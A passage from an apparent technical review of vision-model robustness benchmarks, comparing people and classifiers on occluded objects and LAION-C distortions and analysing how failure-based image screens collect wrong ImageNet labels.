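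Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552, which had eight pictures per class at each level and left out small or blurred objects. They chose from menus that went from broad categories to specific ones, so they did not have to remember all 23 classes. Kassaw and colleagues excluded two people who did much worse than others on the same pictures. The table gives accuracy on the 552 pictures in per cent and the loss in percentage points.

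| Viewer | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Loss from level 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 14.7 |
| Swin-B with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 | 16.8 |
| DeiT-B with CutMix (transformer) | 88.6 | 83.2 | 73.4 | 15.2 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 6.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 17.9 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 | 17.4 |
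| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 20.1 |
| CompositionalNet (built for occlusion) | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 23.9 |

Swin lost 16.8 points, but people lost 14.7 on the same pictures, so Swin's drop is not strong evidence of a serious weakness. Swin scored only 2.5 points below people at level 1 and 2.8 below at level 2. Each level has 184 pictures, so Swin's score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the true gap could be zero or twice as large.

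The convolutional networks are further behind, but most of that gap already exists at level 0. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no model has a special advantage under occlusion, and that improving a model on ordinary pictures also improves it on occluded ones. Mixup and CutMix, which combine training images, made little consistent difference. CompositionalNet, which represents objects as collections of parts, did worst, although it had beaten older networks on partly hidden vehicles. ViT-B's performance dropped the least under occlusion, but only because it started so low.

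The small gap between Swin and people applies to fairly clear pictures. On the full test set, which includes small and blurred objects, Swin's accuracy fell from 89.4% at level 0 to 59.7% at level 2, and there are no human scores for comparison. IRUO also does not mark pictures in which one animal hides another of the same class. A model can classify these pictures correctly by recognising the animal in front.

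### Pasted occluders

Photographs with real occluders may also be more crowded than photographs without them, or show the object from further away. To remove such differences, Kassaw and colleagues pasted boxes, noise, textures and cut-out objects onto the level 0 pictures. When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin scored 73.1% to 79.3% with pasted occluders, depending on the type, and 59.7% with real ones. ResNet-50 scored 40.5% to 54.0% with pasted occluders and 46.8% with real ones.

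Accuracy under pasted occluders therefore poorly predicts accuracy in real scenes. Kassaw and colleagues defend pasted occluders only as a way to rank models, because a statistical test showed that the rankings under different occluders were not random. But the test does not show that the rankings agree. ViT-B, for example, ranked eighth of 14 models under real occluders at level 1 and last under every pasted type.

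OOD-CV-v2, the benchmark of ten rigid object classes, also uses pasted occluders. Zhao and colleagues placed cut-out animals, plants and people over 40 to 60% of each object and 20 to 40% of its surroundings. The table gives accuracy for classification and 3D pose, and mean average precision for detection.

| Task and model | Ordinary | Occluded |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, ResNet-50 | 83.9 | 58.5 |
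| Classification, MobileNetV3-Large | 79.5 | 53.2 |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| Detection, RetinaNet | 43.9 | 16.8 |
| 3D pose, ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

In every row, occlusion lowered the score more than unusual shape, pose, texture, context or weather did. Zhao and colleagues say ResNet-50 lost 15.4 points in classification, but the scores they report differ by 25.4. They list NeMo, the pose model with an explicit 3D representation, at 62.2% under occlusion in one table and 50.8% in another, so its actual performance under occlusion is unclear.

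Two similar data augmentation methods, AugMix and PixMix, each raised ResNet-50's classification accuracy on occluded objects by just over one point. PixMix helped more in detection, where it raised Faster R-CNN's score from 10.0 to 18.5. Occlusion combined with an unfamiliar pose reduced ResNet-50's classification accuracy to 40.1%. Accuracy would have been about 53% if each factor had removed the same share of correct answers as it did alone.

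Zhao and colleagues did not test people, so these losses do not show how the models compare with humans. The mix of classes also changes, with cars making up 31% of the occluded pictures but 8% of the ordinary ones. Occlusion was the most harmful factor when about half of each object was covered, but smaller occluders might have done less harm than changes in context or weather.

### Accuracy as coverage increases

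In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026) directly varied how much of an object was hidden, by placing a black rectangle inside the bounding box of each object in PASCAL3D+ and enlarging the rectangle in steps. Their model estimates an object's orientation rather than naming the object, with the same 30-degree tolerance as in OOD-CV.

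| Share of bounding box covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| About 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

Accuracy fell 5 points when the first 40% of the box was covered, and almost 24 points when coverage rose from 70% to 80%. If naming accuracy follows a similar curve, the score for a broad band such as "more than half hidden" will depend heavily on how many of its pictures are close to 50% hidden and how many are close to 80%.

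The type of occluder matters as well as how much it covers. Fischer and colleagues' model scored 63.0% on another version of the dataset, in which realistic pasted occluders cover 60 to 80% of each object. Orient Anything V2 scored 70.6%, so the pictures probably still contained useful information that the first model did not use. However, Orient Anything V2 takes larger images, and its training data overlap with the test photographs.

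### Diffuse occluders and the largest gap

The largest gap between people and classifiers appears when an occluder breaks the object into many small pieces. Kassaw and colleagues define an occluder's diffuseness as the average share of each covered pixel's neighbours that are uncovered. For an isolated square block n pixels wide, counting four neighbours per pixel, this works out as

diffuseness = 4n / 4n² = 1/n

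A single covered pixel therefore has a diffuseness of 1, and a block 16 pixels wide has a diffuseness of about 0.06.

One experiment covered objects with solid grey boxes, with grids or parallel lines, or with slanted lines. At high occlusion levels, Swin was almost as accurate as people when a box hid the object, but clearly worse when lines hid the same amount. The reported difference was about 9% at the highest level, where 70 to 90% of the object was covered. A second experiment varied the size of evenly spaced blocks. Swin fell furthest behind people when the blocks were at most 4 pixels wide, and hardly at all when they were 16 pixels wide.

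Swin's design may explain this. The network first divides a picture into patches, typically 4 × 4 pixels. A large occluder covers whole patches, which the network can learn to ignore, while a fine pattern puts some of the occluder into almost every patch. Maps of the regions that a related transformer relies on fit this explanation, but they are only examples.

The evidence is also limited. Five people took part in each experiment and rated 250 pictures in total, or about 20 for each combination of occluder and level in the first experiment. The occluders were regular grey patterns, not real leaves or fences, and Swin had not been trained on anything like them.

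The colour of whatever hides an object can also affect how well models recognise it. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew lines over half of each of 80 ImageNet photographs. The lines were black, or matched a colour from the object or the scene. ViT-B/16, a transformer, classified 71 of the photographs correctly in every condition, compared with only 18 for ResNet-101. The older convolutional networks did worst with black lines, perhaps because these add strong false edges.

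In the study, 165 people saw each picture for 150 milliseconds, then judged whether a second, uncovered picture showed the same class. Their accuracy fell from 93.0% without lines to 87.4% with black lines and 85.5% with lines in the scene's colours. The models had to choose among 1,000 classes, so their scores cannot be compared directly with the human scores.

Outside the laboratory, people can also use movement to see objects behind leaves. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers, 2026) simulated foliage that hid about 90% of a moving object in each frame. Over about 26 frames, 84% of the object became visible at some point. Lining up the frames on the object and averaging them cut a standard classifier's error rate by 68%. Movement cannot explain the gap that Kassaw and colleagues found, though, because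 their human participants saw still pictures.

### Multimodal language models and hidden parts

Multimodal models from 2025 and earlier did much worse than people on questions about the hidden parts of objects. It is still unclear whether they are also worse at naming partly hidden objects, because the main benchmarks test other skills and usually include the object's name in the question.

For *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) pasted generated objects into 1,365 photographs and wrote 4,588 multiple-choice questions about them. They left out pictures in which the target was too hidden to recognise. The table compares the best of their 22 models with three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions.

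| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object hide part of another? | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Is the named object partly hidden? | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| Choose the right description of the whole object | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
| Draw a conclusion that depends on the hidden part | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Estimate the occlusion level to within 5 points | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |

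Most models tended to answer that an object was not hidden when it was. Reasoning before answering raised three models' overall scores by about 5 points, but they remained far below people's. On the description task, the 22 models averaged 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least two fifths was. Liu and colleagues do not report human scores by how much of the object was hidden, so some of that decline may be unavoidable. A model may also fail the last task because it is bad at estimating percentages.

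Testing models on the same images with nothing hidden shows how much of their error comes from occlusion. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to count objects arranged in a regular pattern, with and without a black box over some of them. Error was the difference between the true count and the answer, divided by their sum, so answering 10 for 12 objects gives an error of 2/22, or 9.1%. On real photographs, GPT-4o's average error was 13.34% without the box and 14.75% with it. On a sample of 100 covered photographs, its error was 14.09%, compared with 3.79% for people. Because the box added only about 1.4 points to GPT-4o's error, most of the difference between it and people therefore came from counting. For the other three models, the box added between 6.6 and 10.4 points.

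The gap between people and models is larger on video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the same questions before and after masks hide parts of the video. On one set of 196 questions, five people averaged 95% on the original videos and 92% on the masked ones, so they kept about 97% of their correct answers. The models kept at most 35% of theirs. Some of the models' losses may reflect caution, because the masked version added the answer "Cannot determine from the video", though people had that option too.

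## Distortions that web-scale training data do not contain

LAION-C also hides parts of objects, but Li and colleagues designed it to test models on kinds of images absent from their training data. They argue that ImageNet-C can no longer do this because blur, noise and compression are common on the web. They expected LAION-C's six distortions to be very rare there.

### Why rare distortions can still become familiar

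The ImageNet-C paper discourages training on the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Web-scale pretraining makes exposure to them hard to avoid, and a model can learn a distortion even if it is rare in the training data. In a small experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on mixtures of noisy and blurred images and tested them on noisy ones. The error rate stayed low until the share of noisy training images was close to zero.

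Training can also make a network more robust to a distortion that is missing from its training data, if the data contain a similar one. When Mintun and colleagues overlaid shifted copies of training images, networks became better at recognising images with motion blur, which looks similar. To test how far such gains extend, they built a version of ImageNet-C from corruptions that look unlike the original 15. Training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did much worse on the new version. LAION-C likewise uses distortions chosen to look unlike those in web-scale training data.

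Generated images mostly lack the flaws of real photographs, so models trained on them provide another comparison. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tested CLIP and SynCLIP, a counterpart trained on generated images. Shot noise reduced CLIP's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.1% and SynCLIP's from 55.1% to 19.9%, so CLIP kept 65% of its clean-image accuracy and SynCLIP kept 36%. This fits the view that models learn to handle noise from real data, although SynCLIP was also less accurate on clean images.

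### Six distortions at five strengths

The table shows the weakest and strongest of the five settings for each distortion.

| Distortion | Effect | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colours | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% |
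| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric Shapes | Scatters circles, squares and stars over the picture | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Scatters 16-pixel patches of other photographs over the picture | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of cells in a 14 × 14 grid | ±50 | ±150 to 255 |

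The paper's text describes the Mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but its table lists them as tile sizes. Tile size makes more sense because larger tiles leave less of the original picture.

The Mosaic and Stickers distortions add misleading details, so a model has to use the picture as a whole. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy texture, which many networks rely on. Geometric Shapes tests whether a viewer can mentally complete a hidden object, and Luminance Checkerboard tests whether it can adjust to local changes in light.

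Li and colleagues applied the distortions to photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "bird", "chair" and "tool", so that people could take the test without learning hundreds of names. Each broad class has 273 photographs, which gives 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 distorted images. They checked the photographs by hand and removed any that showed objects from two of the classes.

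Li and colleagues considered model performance when choosing distortions, but did not use model errors to select photographs. In early tests, models handled simpler distortions well, so they chose harder ones. They then set the strongest level so that either people or a ViT-B classifier would do no better than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. Low average scores therefore partly reflect the test's design. Comparing how different people and models score on the same kinds of image is more informative.

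### Three arguments for novelty

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION's images than ImageNet-C is. The first is a search of LAION-400M, which easily turned up pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. They do not report a similar search for LAION-C's distortions, so this evidence does not show that those distortions are unfamiliar. The code for one of them, Glitched, was inspired by a public program for making glitched pictures, which suggests that at least some similar images exist online.

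The second argument is that LAION-C is harder for models. Li and colleagues reason that a model which solves a test almost perfectly either generalises very well or was trained on similar images, so the harder of two tests is probably the less familiar one. But an image can also be hard because it contains little information. No model can classify an entirely black picture, however many it was trained on.

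The argument may also be circular. Li and colleagues chose distortions that were hard for models and strengthened them until accuracy fell to chance. If they then treat low accuracy as evidence that a distortion is new, any sufficiently strong distortion will count as new. By the same reasoning, Luminance Checkerboard may not be new, because one CLIP-based classifier scores 98.6% on it.

The third argument uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much two collections of images differ. A network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, then

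FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Li and colleagues used features from a CLIP model and found that LAION-C is at a distance of about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is at a distance of about 40.

No figure is given for the distance between LAION and the same photographs without distortion, but it would not be zero. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) searched LAION's captions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and obtained a dataset that looked very different from ImageNet. Part of each distance therefore comes from the choice of photographs.

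A stronger distortion can also increase the distance without being any newer. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the measure and tested it on images with added black rectangles, swirls and noise, where the distance was meant to rise as each disturbance grew. To separate novelty from strength, Li and colleagues could have compared their distortions with versions of the ImageNet-C distortions that were equally hard for people.

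The most serious problem is that the distance compares the averages of whole collections. If one LAION image in 10,000 were a photomosaic, the averages would hardly change, but two billion training images would include 200,000 photomosaics. Mintun and colleagues found that the distance between averages predicted errors poorly, and that the distance from a test corruption to the single closest training alteration predicted them better. On a set of small images, the rank correlation between this second distance and the error rate exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

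Researchers could run a similar test for LAION-C by searching LAION for the images closest to each kind of distortion. They could then delete those images and retrain a model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings and other renditions. Most of these distortions are plausibly rarer in LAION than blur or noise, but without such a test it is not certain that they are absent.

Models with private training data are harder still to test. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, try to avoid the problem by changing the definition of out-of-distribution. In their benchmark of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, an object counts as out-of-distribution if it is unrelated to the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form, even if its class is common. They use low image-text matching scores from several models to find candidate objects, which people then check. This method can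 identify objects that models tend to overlook, but a low matching score does not show that similar pictures were missing from the training data. Lin and colleagues also count lower accuracy on these objects as evidence, which brings back the same circularity.

### People and models on the same distortions

Li and colleagues tested 58 image classifiers and two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The classifiers were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and for each of 16 broad classes, the researchers averaged the probabilities of its ImageNet classes. They gave each language model a sample of 48,000 images and asked it to name one of the 16 classes, guessing if unsure.

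Nineteen students took the same kind of test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures, half with one distortion and half with another, for 11,400 trials in total. They practised on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths.

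| Viewer | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Luminance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person on each distortion | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP-based | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
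| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |

The best models matched or beat the best people on most of this new test. EVA02-L, a vision transformer, beat the best person on four distortions, trailed by half a point on Glitched, and clearly lost only on Mosaic. It beat the average person on all six distortions. People did better than every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines.

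Each person saw only two distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the scores in the top row come from different people. Each person's score on a distortion is based on 300 pictures and has a standard error of almost 3 points. The highest of six scores tends to slightly overstate that person's ability, which makes the models' large leads on the last three distortions more convincing. The differences on Vertical Lines and Glitched are too small to show whether people or models do better.

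The models also had an advantage that has little to do with distortion, because they had trained on ImageNet photographs from the same source as the test photographs. They may have learned which backgrounds go with which classes. Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on Stickers partly by using bits of background. Covering the object completely and leaving the background visible could test this.

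GPT-4o outperformed the average person overall. When it failed on Stickers, it typically named something shown on one of the patches. Gemini made the same kind of mistake.

Models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can perform very differently on LAION-C. Two ViT-B classifiers score 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet, but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. The model pretrained on LAION-2B scores lower, but it also divides images into larger patches, which may explain the difference.

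Li and colleagues claim that LAION-C produces a much wider spread of model scores than other benchmarks do. For nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, they report a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks. But the four LAION-2B models in their main results have overall scores between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only 10 points. The 27% figure probably includes score differences between weak and strong distortions.

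The ranking of models also changes less than the scores. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.66. If no scores are tied, the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### Error consistency and its limits

To measure whether people and models fail on the same pictures, which accuracy does not show, Li and colleagues used error consistency (κ). This measure, from Geirhos and colleagues, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same pictures. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate viewers would have a κ of 0.4 if the second copied the first on 40% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

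On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models rival people by using different strategies. They note that the range matches the one in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which tested older models, and infer that newer models have not become more human-like.

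A low κ can also result from a difference in accuracy. On Geometric Shapes, the average person scores 34.3% and EVA-G scores 81.0%. Suppose EVA-G recognised every picture that people recognised, plus many more:

- Observed agreement: 1 − (0.810 − 0.343) = 0.533
- Expected agreement: 0.343 × 0.810 + 0.657 × 0.190 = 0.403
- κ = (0.533 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) = 0.22

So κ could not exceed about 0.22 here, even if the errors overlapped as much as possible. On Mosaic, where people and the best models are about equally accurate, κ could be close to 1.

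Combining pictures with different distortion strengths has the opposite effect. Suppose a person and a model both score 90% on weak distortions and 10% on strong ones, and their errors are independent at each strength. Then κ is 0 at each strength but 0.64 across equal numbers of both, because the person and the model both make more errors on strong distortions. Li and colleagues say they compared each model with a single list of human answers, so their values may include this effect.

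Their experiment also has no measure of how consistent two people are with each other, because each person saw different pictures and each image has only one human answer. A κ of 0.4 may be low, or it may be close to the value for two people on such heavily distorted pictures.

Klein and colleagues, two of whom helped make LAION-C, point out that the LAION-C study gave no confidence intervals for κ. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per viewer and accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed the earlier comparison of 52 models, they confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with models, but the differences between similarly ranked models were too uncertain to rank them exactly.

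### Usable information after distortion

The experiment that fine-tuned ViT-H, a large CLIP-based classifier, on mosaics and stickers covered all six distortions. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Distortion | All strengths | Strongest only |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 → 80.6 | 14.7 → 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 → 93.6 | 19.4 → 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 → 96.8 | 47.1 → 93.4 |
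| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 → 97.8 | 56.6 → 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 → 89.8 | 6.3 → 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 → 67.4 | 8.1 → 14.3 |

Most of the pictures contain information that the model had not been using. The most striking result is for Vertical Lines, where the model rose from 19.4% to 90.0% at the strongest setting.

The exception is the strongest version of Stickers, where even the fine-tuned model scored not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues estimate that at this level the patches hide 92% of the object. If the 1,200 patches fall at random, they should hide more than 99% of the middle of the picture. Failure on these images is therefore weak evidence that a model's vision is flawed.

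The size of the gain from fine-tuning is uncertain for Stickers and Geometric Shapes. The paper's main results give averages of 24.6% and 64.4% before fine-tuning, but its breakdown by distortion strength implies 45.4% and 12.3%. The two sets of figures are closer after fine-tuning, and both show an improvement.

This experiment is also better evidence than difficulty alone that the distortions are new to the model. If the model had already learned to handle them, further training on them should have helped less. But fine-tuning on ImageNet-C's corruptions might also help, and Li and colleagues do not report that comparison.

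### What artificial images say about real use

Li and colleagues accept that their distortions, such as covering a photograph with 1,000 stars and circles, are highly artificial. They argue that a new test has to be artificial because the training data of models trained on LAION probably included every realistic kind of corruption. In a summary for general readers, they say the purpose is to make vision models more reliable in situations their training did not cover. The distortions represent such situations, which nobody can list in advance.

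Artificial images have a good record as scientific tools. Geirhos and colleagues point out that neuroscientists discovered important properties of visual brain cells by showing animals simple bars, which are also unlike natural scenes. This justifies using LAION-C to study how a model recognises objects, but predicting which model will work best in a car or a hospital requires a link between LAION-C scores and performance there.

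Researchers who study milder distortions disagree about how closely performance on artificial corruptions tracks real-world performance. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial corruptions with photographs taken in bad weather and found that average performance on the two was strongly correlated. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, warn that scores on artificial corruptions do not always predict robustness to real changes, and that their predictive power depends on which corruptions are chosen.

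Neither result transfers easily to LAION-C, because a mosaic of unrelated photographs does not imitate any particular condition the way artificial fog imitates real fog. Stickers and Geometric Shapes come closest to a natural condition, since they hide parts of objects, but accuracy on objects behind pasted occluders has already proved a poor predictor of accuracy on objects behind real ones. A direct test would check whether, among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those with higher LAION-C scores also make fewer errors in real conditions that none of them trained on.

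Any novelty may also be temporary. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images and code are public, and later web collections may include them. *Back to Source* (2026) already uses the six distortions to study models that keep adapting to the images they receive. This measures how well a model adjusts to a distortion after exposure to it, whereas LAION-C was meant to measure how well a model performs on first exposure.

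## Wrong and ambiguous labels among hard images

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard keep only images that chosen models get wrong. Selecting images this way also tends to keep those with wrong labels. LAION-C did not use model errors to select photographs.

### Four kinds of label problem

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that the crowdworkers who checked ImageNet's pictures saw only the suggested class. A worker could accept a plausible label without knowing that another class fitted better.

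The first three examples in the table come from their study and the last from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A tiger labelled "tiger cat" | The right answer counts as an error |
| Several valid labels | A desk with objects from at least 12 classes, labelled only "mouse" | Most right answers count as errors |
| Overlapping classes | "Laptop" and "notebook computer" | The model has to guess which name the label uses |
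| Unrecognisable object | White cream on skin, which could be sunscreen or body paint | The picture does not settle the answer |

Only the first problem is strictly a label error, because the label names something that is not in the picture. Accepting more than one answer solves the second and third problems. In the fourth, the label may be correct, but no viewer can confirm it from the image.

One class can have several of these problems. Kisel and colleagues ran an OpenCLIP model on the training images labelled "tiger cat", a class meant for striped domestic cats. The model classified 57.2% of them as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. It never classified an image labelled "tabby" as a tiger, so most of the "tiger cat" images it classified as tigers probably do show tigers. The tabby classifications are harder to judge because the definitions of "tabby" and "tiger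 cat" overlap.

### Two relabellings of ImageNet

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced new labels for ImageNet's validation set, called ReaL, by asking people to judge labels suggested by six models. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept that label without human review. Five raters reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 images. They saw up to eight suggested classes at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for each. For animals, which often take expert knowledge to identify, the original label counted as a sixth rating.

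ReaL assigns 57,553 labels to 46,837 images and none to the other 3,163. A model's answer is correct under ReaL if it matches any accepted label. By this measure, the original ImageNet labels score 90.02% and two models from 2019 and 2020 score about 90.5%, so the models are slightly better than the original labels at predicting what the raters would accept.

ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, let its seven trained annotators choose classes that models had not suggested. They studied related classes together and wrote a working definition of each, then drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first glance. They could consult model suggestions and expert-verified iNaturalist photographs, but they were not specialists. A second round of checks was still under way when the paper appeared.

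| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows contain the wrong labels, about 12% of the set.

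The ReaL and ReImageNet relabellings often disagree about which original labels are wrong. Guo compared them on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision. The original label is wrong under both for 3,008 images, under ReImageNet alone for 2,402 and under ReaL alone for 4,448. The two relabellings therefore disagree on 14% of the images, which is more than the 11% with wrong labels under ReImageNet. Of the labels that are wrong under at least one relabelling, only 31% are wrong under both.

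ReaL rejects more labels mainly because its raters accepted none of the suggested classes for 6% of all images. But labels often differ between relabelling projects. Kisel and colleagues found that about 57% of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one earlier study, yet only 33% of the whole set had the same labels in every study that reviewed them. Any estimate of ImageNet's error rate therefore depends on which labels serve as the reference. Guo uses ReImageNet as the main reference and repeats the analysis with ReaL.

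### How a failure screen collects wrong labels

Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the validation images to measure how many wrong labels remain after different methods of selecting images that classifiers get wrong. A label counts as wrong if ReImageNet's annotators did not find its class, or an equivalent one, in the picture. The label of a picture with several objects counts as correct if it names any of them.

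Four shares describe a screen:

- π is the share of images in the original pool with a wrong label.
- c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen.
- f is the share of all images that survive.
- θ is the share of survivors with a wrong label.

A pool of N images contains πN wrongly labelled ones, of which cπN survive. The total number of survivors is fN. Dividing the first number of survivors by the second gives

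θ = cπN / fN = πc / f

In the strictest test, Guo kept only the images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the main analysis got wrong. This left 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the pool but 61% of the survivors. Rearranging the formula gives the share of wrongly labelled images that survived:

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived, compared with about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones (0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889). A wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely to survive.

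The other four fifths of the wrongly labelled images dropped out because at least one classifier's answer matched the wrong label. This can happen when the label names a look-alike, such as a similar species of snake.

Not all of the correctly labelled survivors are hard to recognise. Another 26% of the survivors have a correct label but show objects from several classes. For 71% of the survivors, at least one classifier named something that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. Only 11% of the survivors, or 204 images, are the kind a benchmark builder would want, showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers named.

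The result also holds under ReaL, by which 69% of the survivors have wrong labels. Guo also ranked all the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the original label, much as software for finding label errors does. In a group of the lowest-ranked images equal in size to the set of survivors, 58% had wrong labels and 77% were also survivors. Benchmark builders who use the strict screen are therefore keeping images chosen by a method that works much like an error detector.

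### Predicting the share of wrong labels

Milder screens collect fewer wrong labels. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. To describe how the share rises as screens become stricter, Guo fitted a power law relating c to f:

ln c = a + β ln f

Substituting this into θ = πc / f gives

θ = π · eᵃ · f^(β − 1)

The fitted values depend on how the screen becomes stricter. When more models have to fail, a is 0.389 and β is 0.581, so halving the number of surviving images multiplies the share of wrong labels by 2^(1 − 0.581), or 1.34. The factor is 1.49 when one model has to fail on more random crops, and 1.24 for the zoomed crops used to build ImageNet-Hard.

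Guo tested the curve by replaying published screens, which means applying their rules to ImageNet's relabelled validation images. The ImageNet-D rule keeps 10.8% of the images. The predicted share of wrong labels is

θ = 0.111 × e^0.389 × 0.108^(−0.419) ≈ 0.416

The measured share was 41.4%. The table compares it with other replays and with new screens on ImageNet-V2. The predictions come from unrounded fits, except the one for ImageNet-A with 1,000 classes, which comes from the published parameters.

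| Screen | Images kept | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A rule, 200 possible answers | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-A rule, 1,000 possible answers | 6.9% | about 32% | 28% |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
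| ImageNet-V2, all 66 fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The curve also worked for 394 screens built from 36 models not used to fit it, with an average error of 2.4 points. But these screens used the same ImageNet images, so they show only that the curve applies to other models.

The ImageNet-A rule lets the model choose among 200 classes instead of 1,000. This removes all confusions with the other 800 classes, so fewer images pass the screen. The share of wrong labels hardly changes, though, because those confusions are about as common for correctly labelled images as for wrongly labelled ones.

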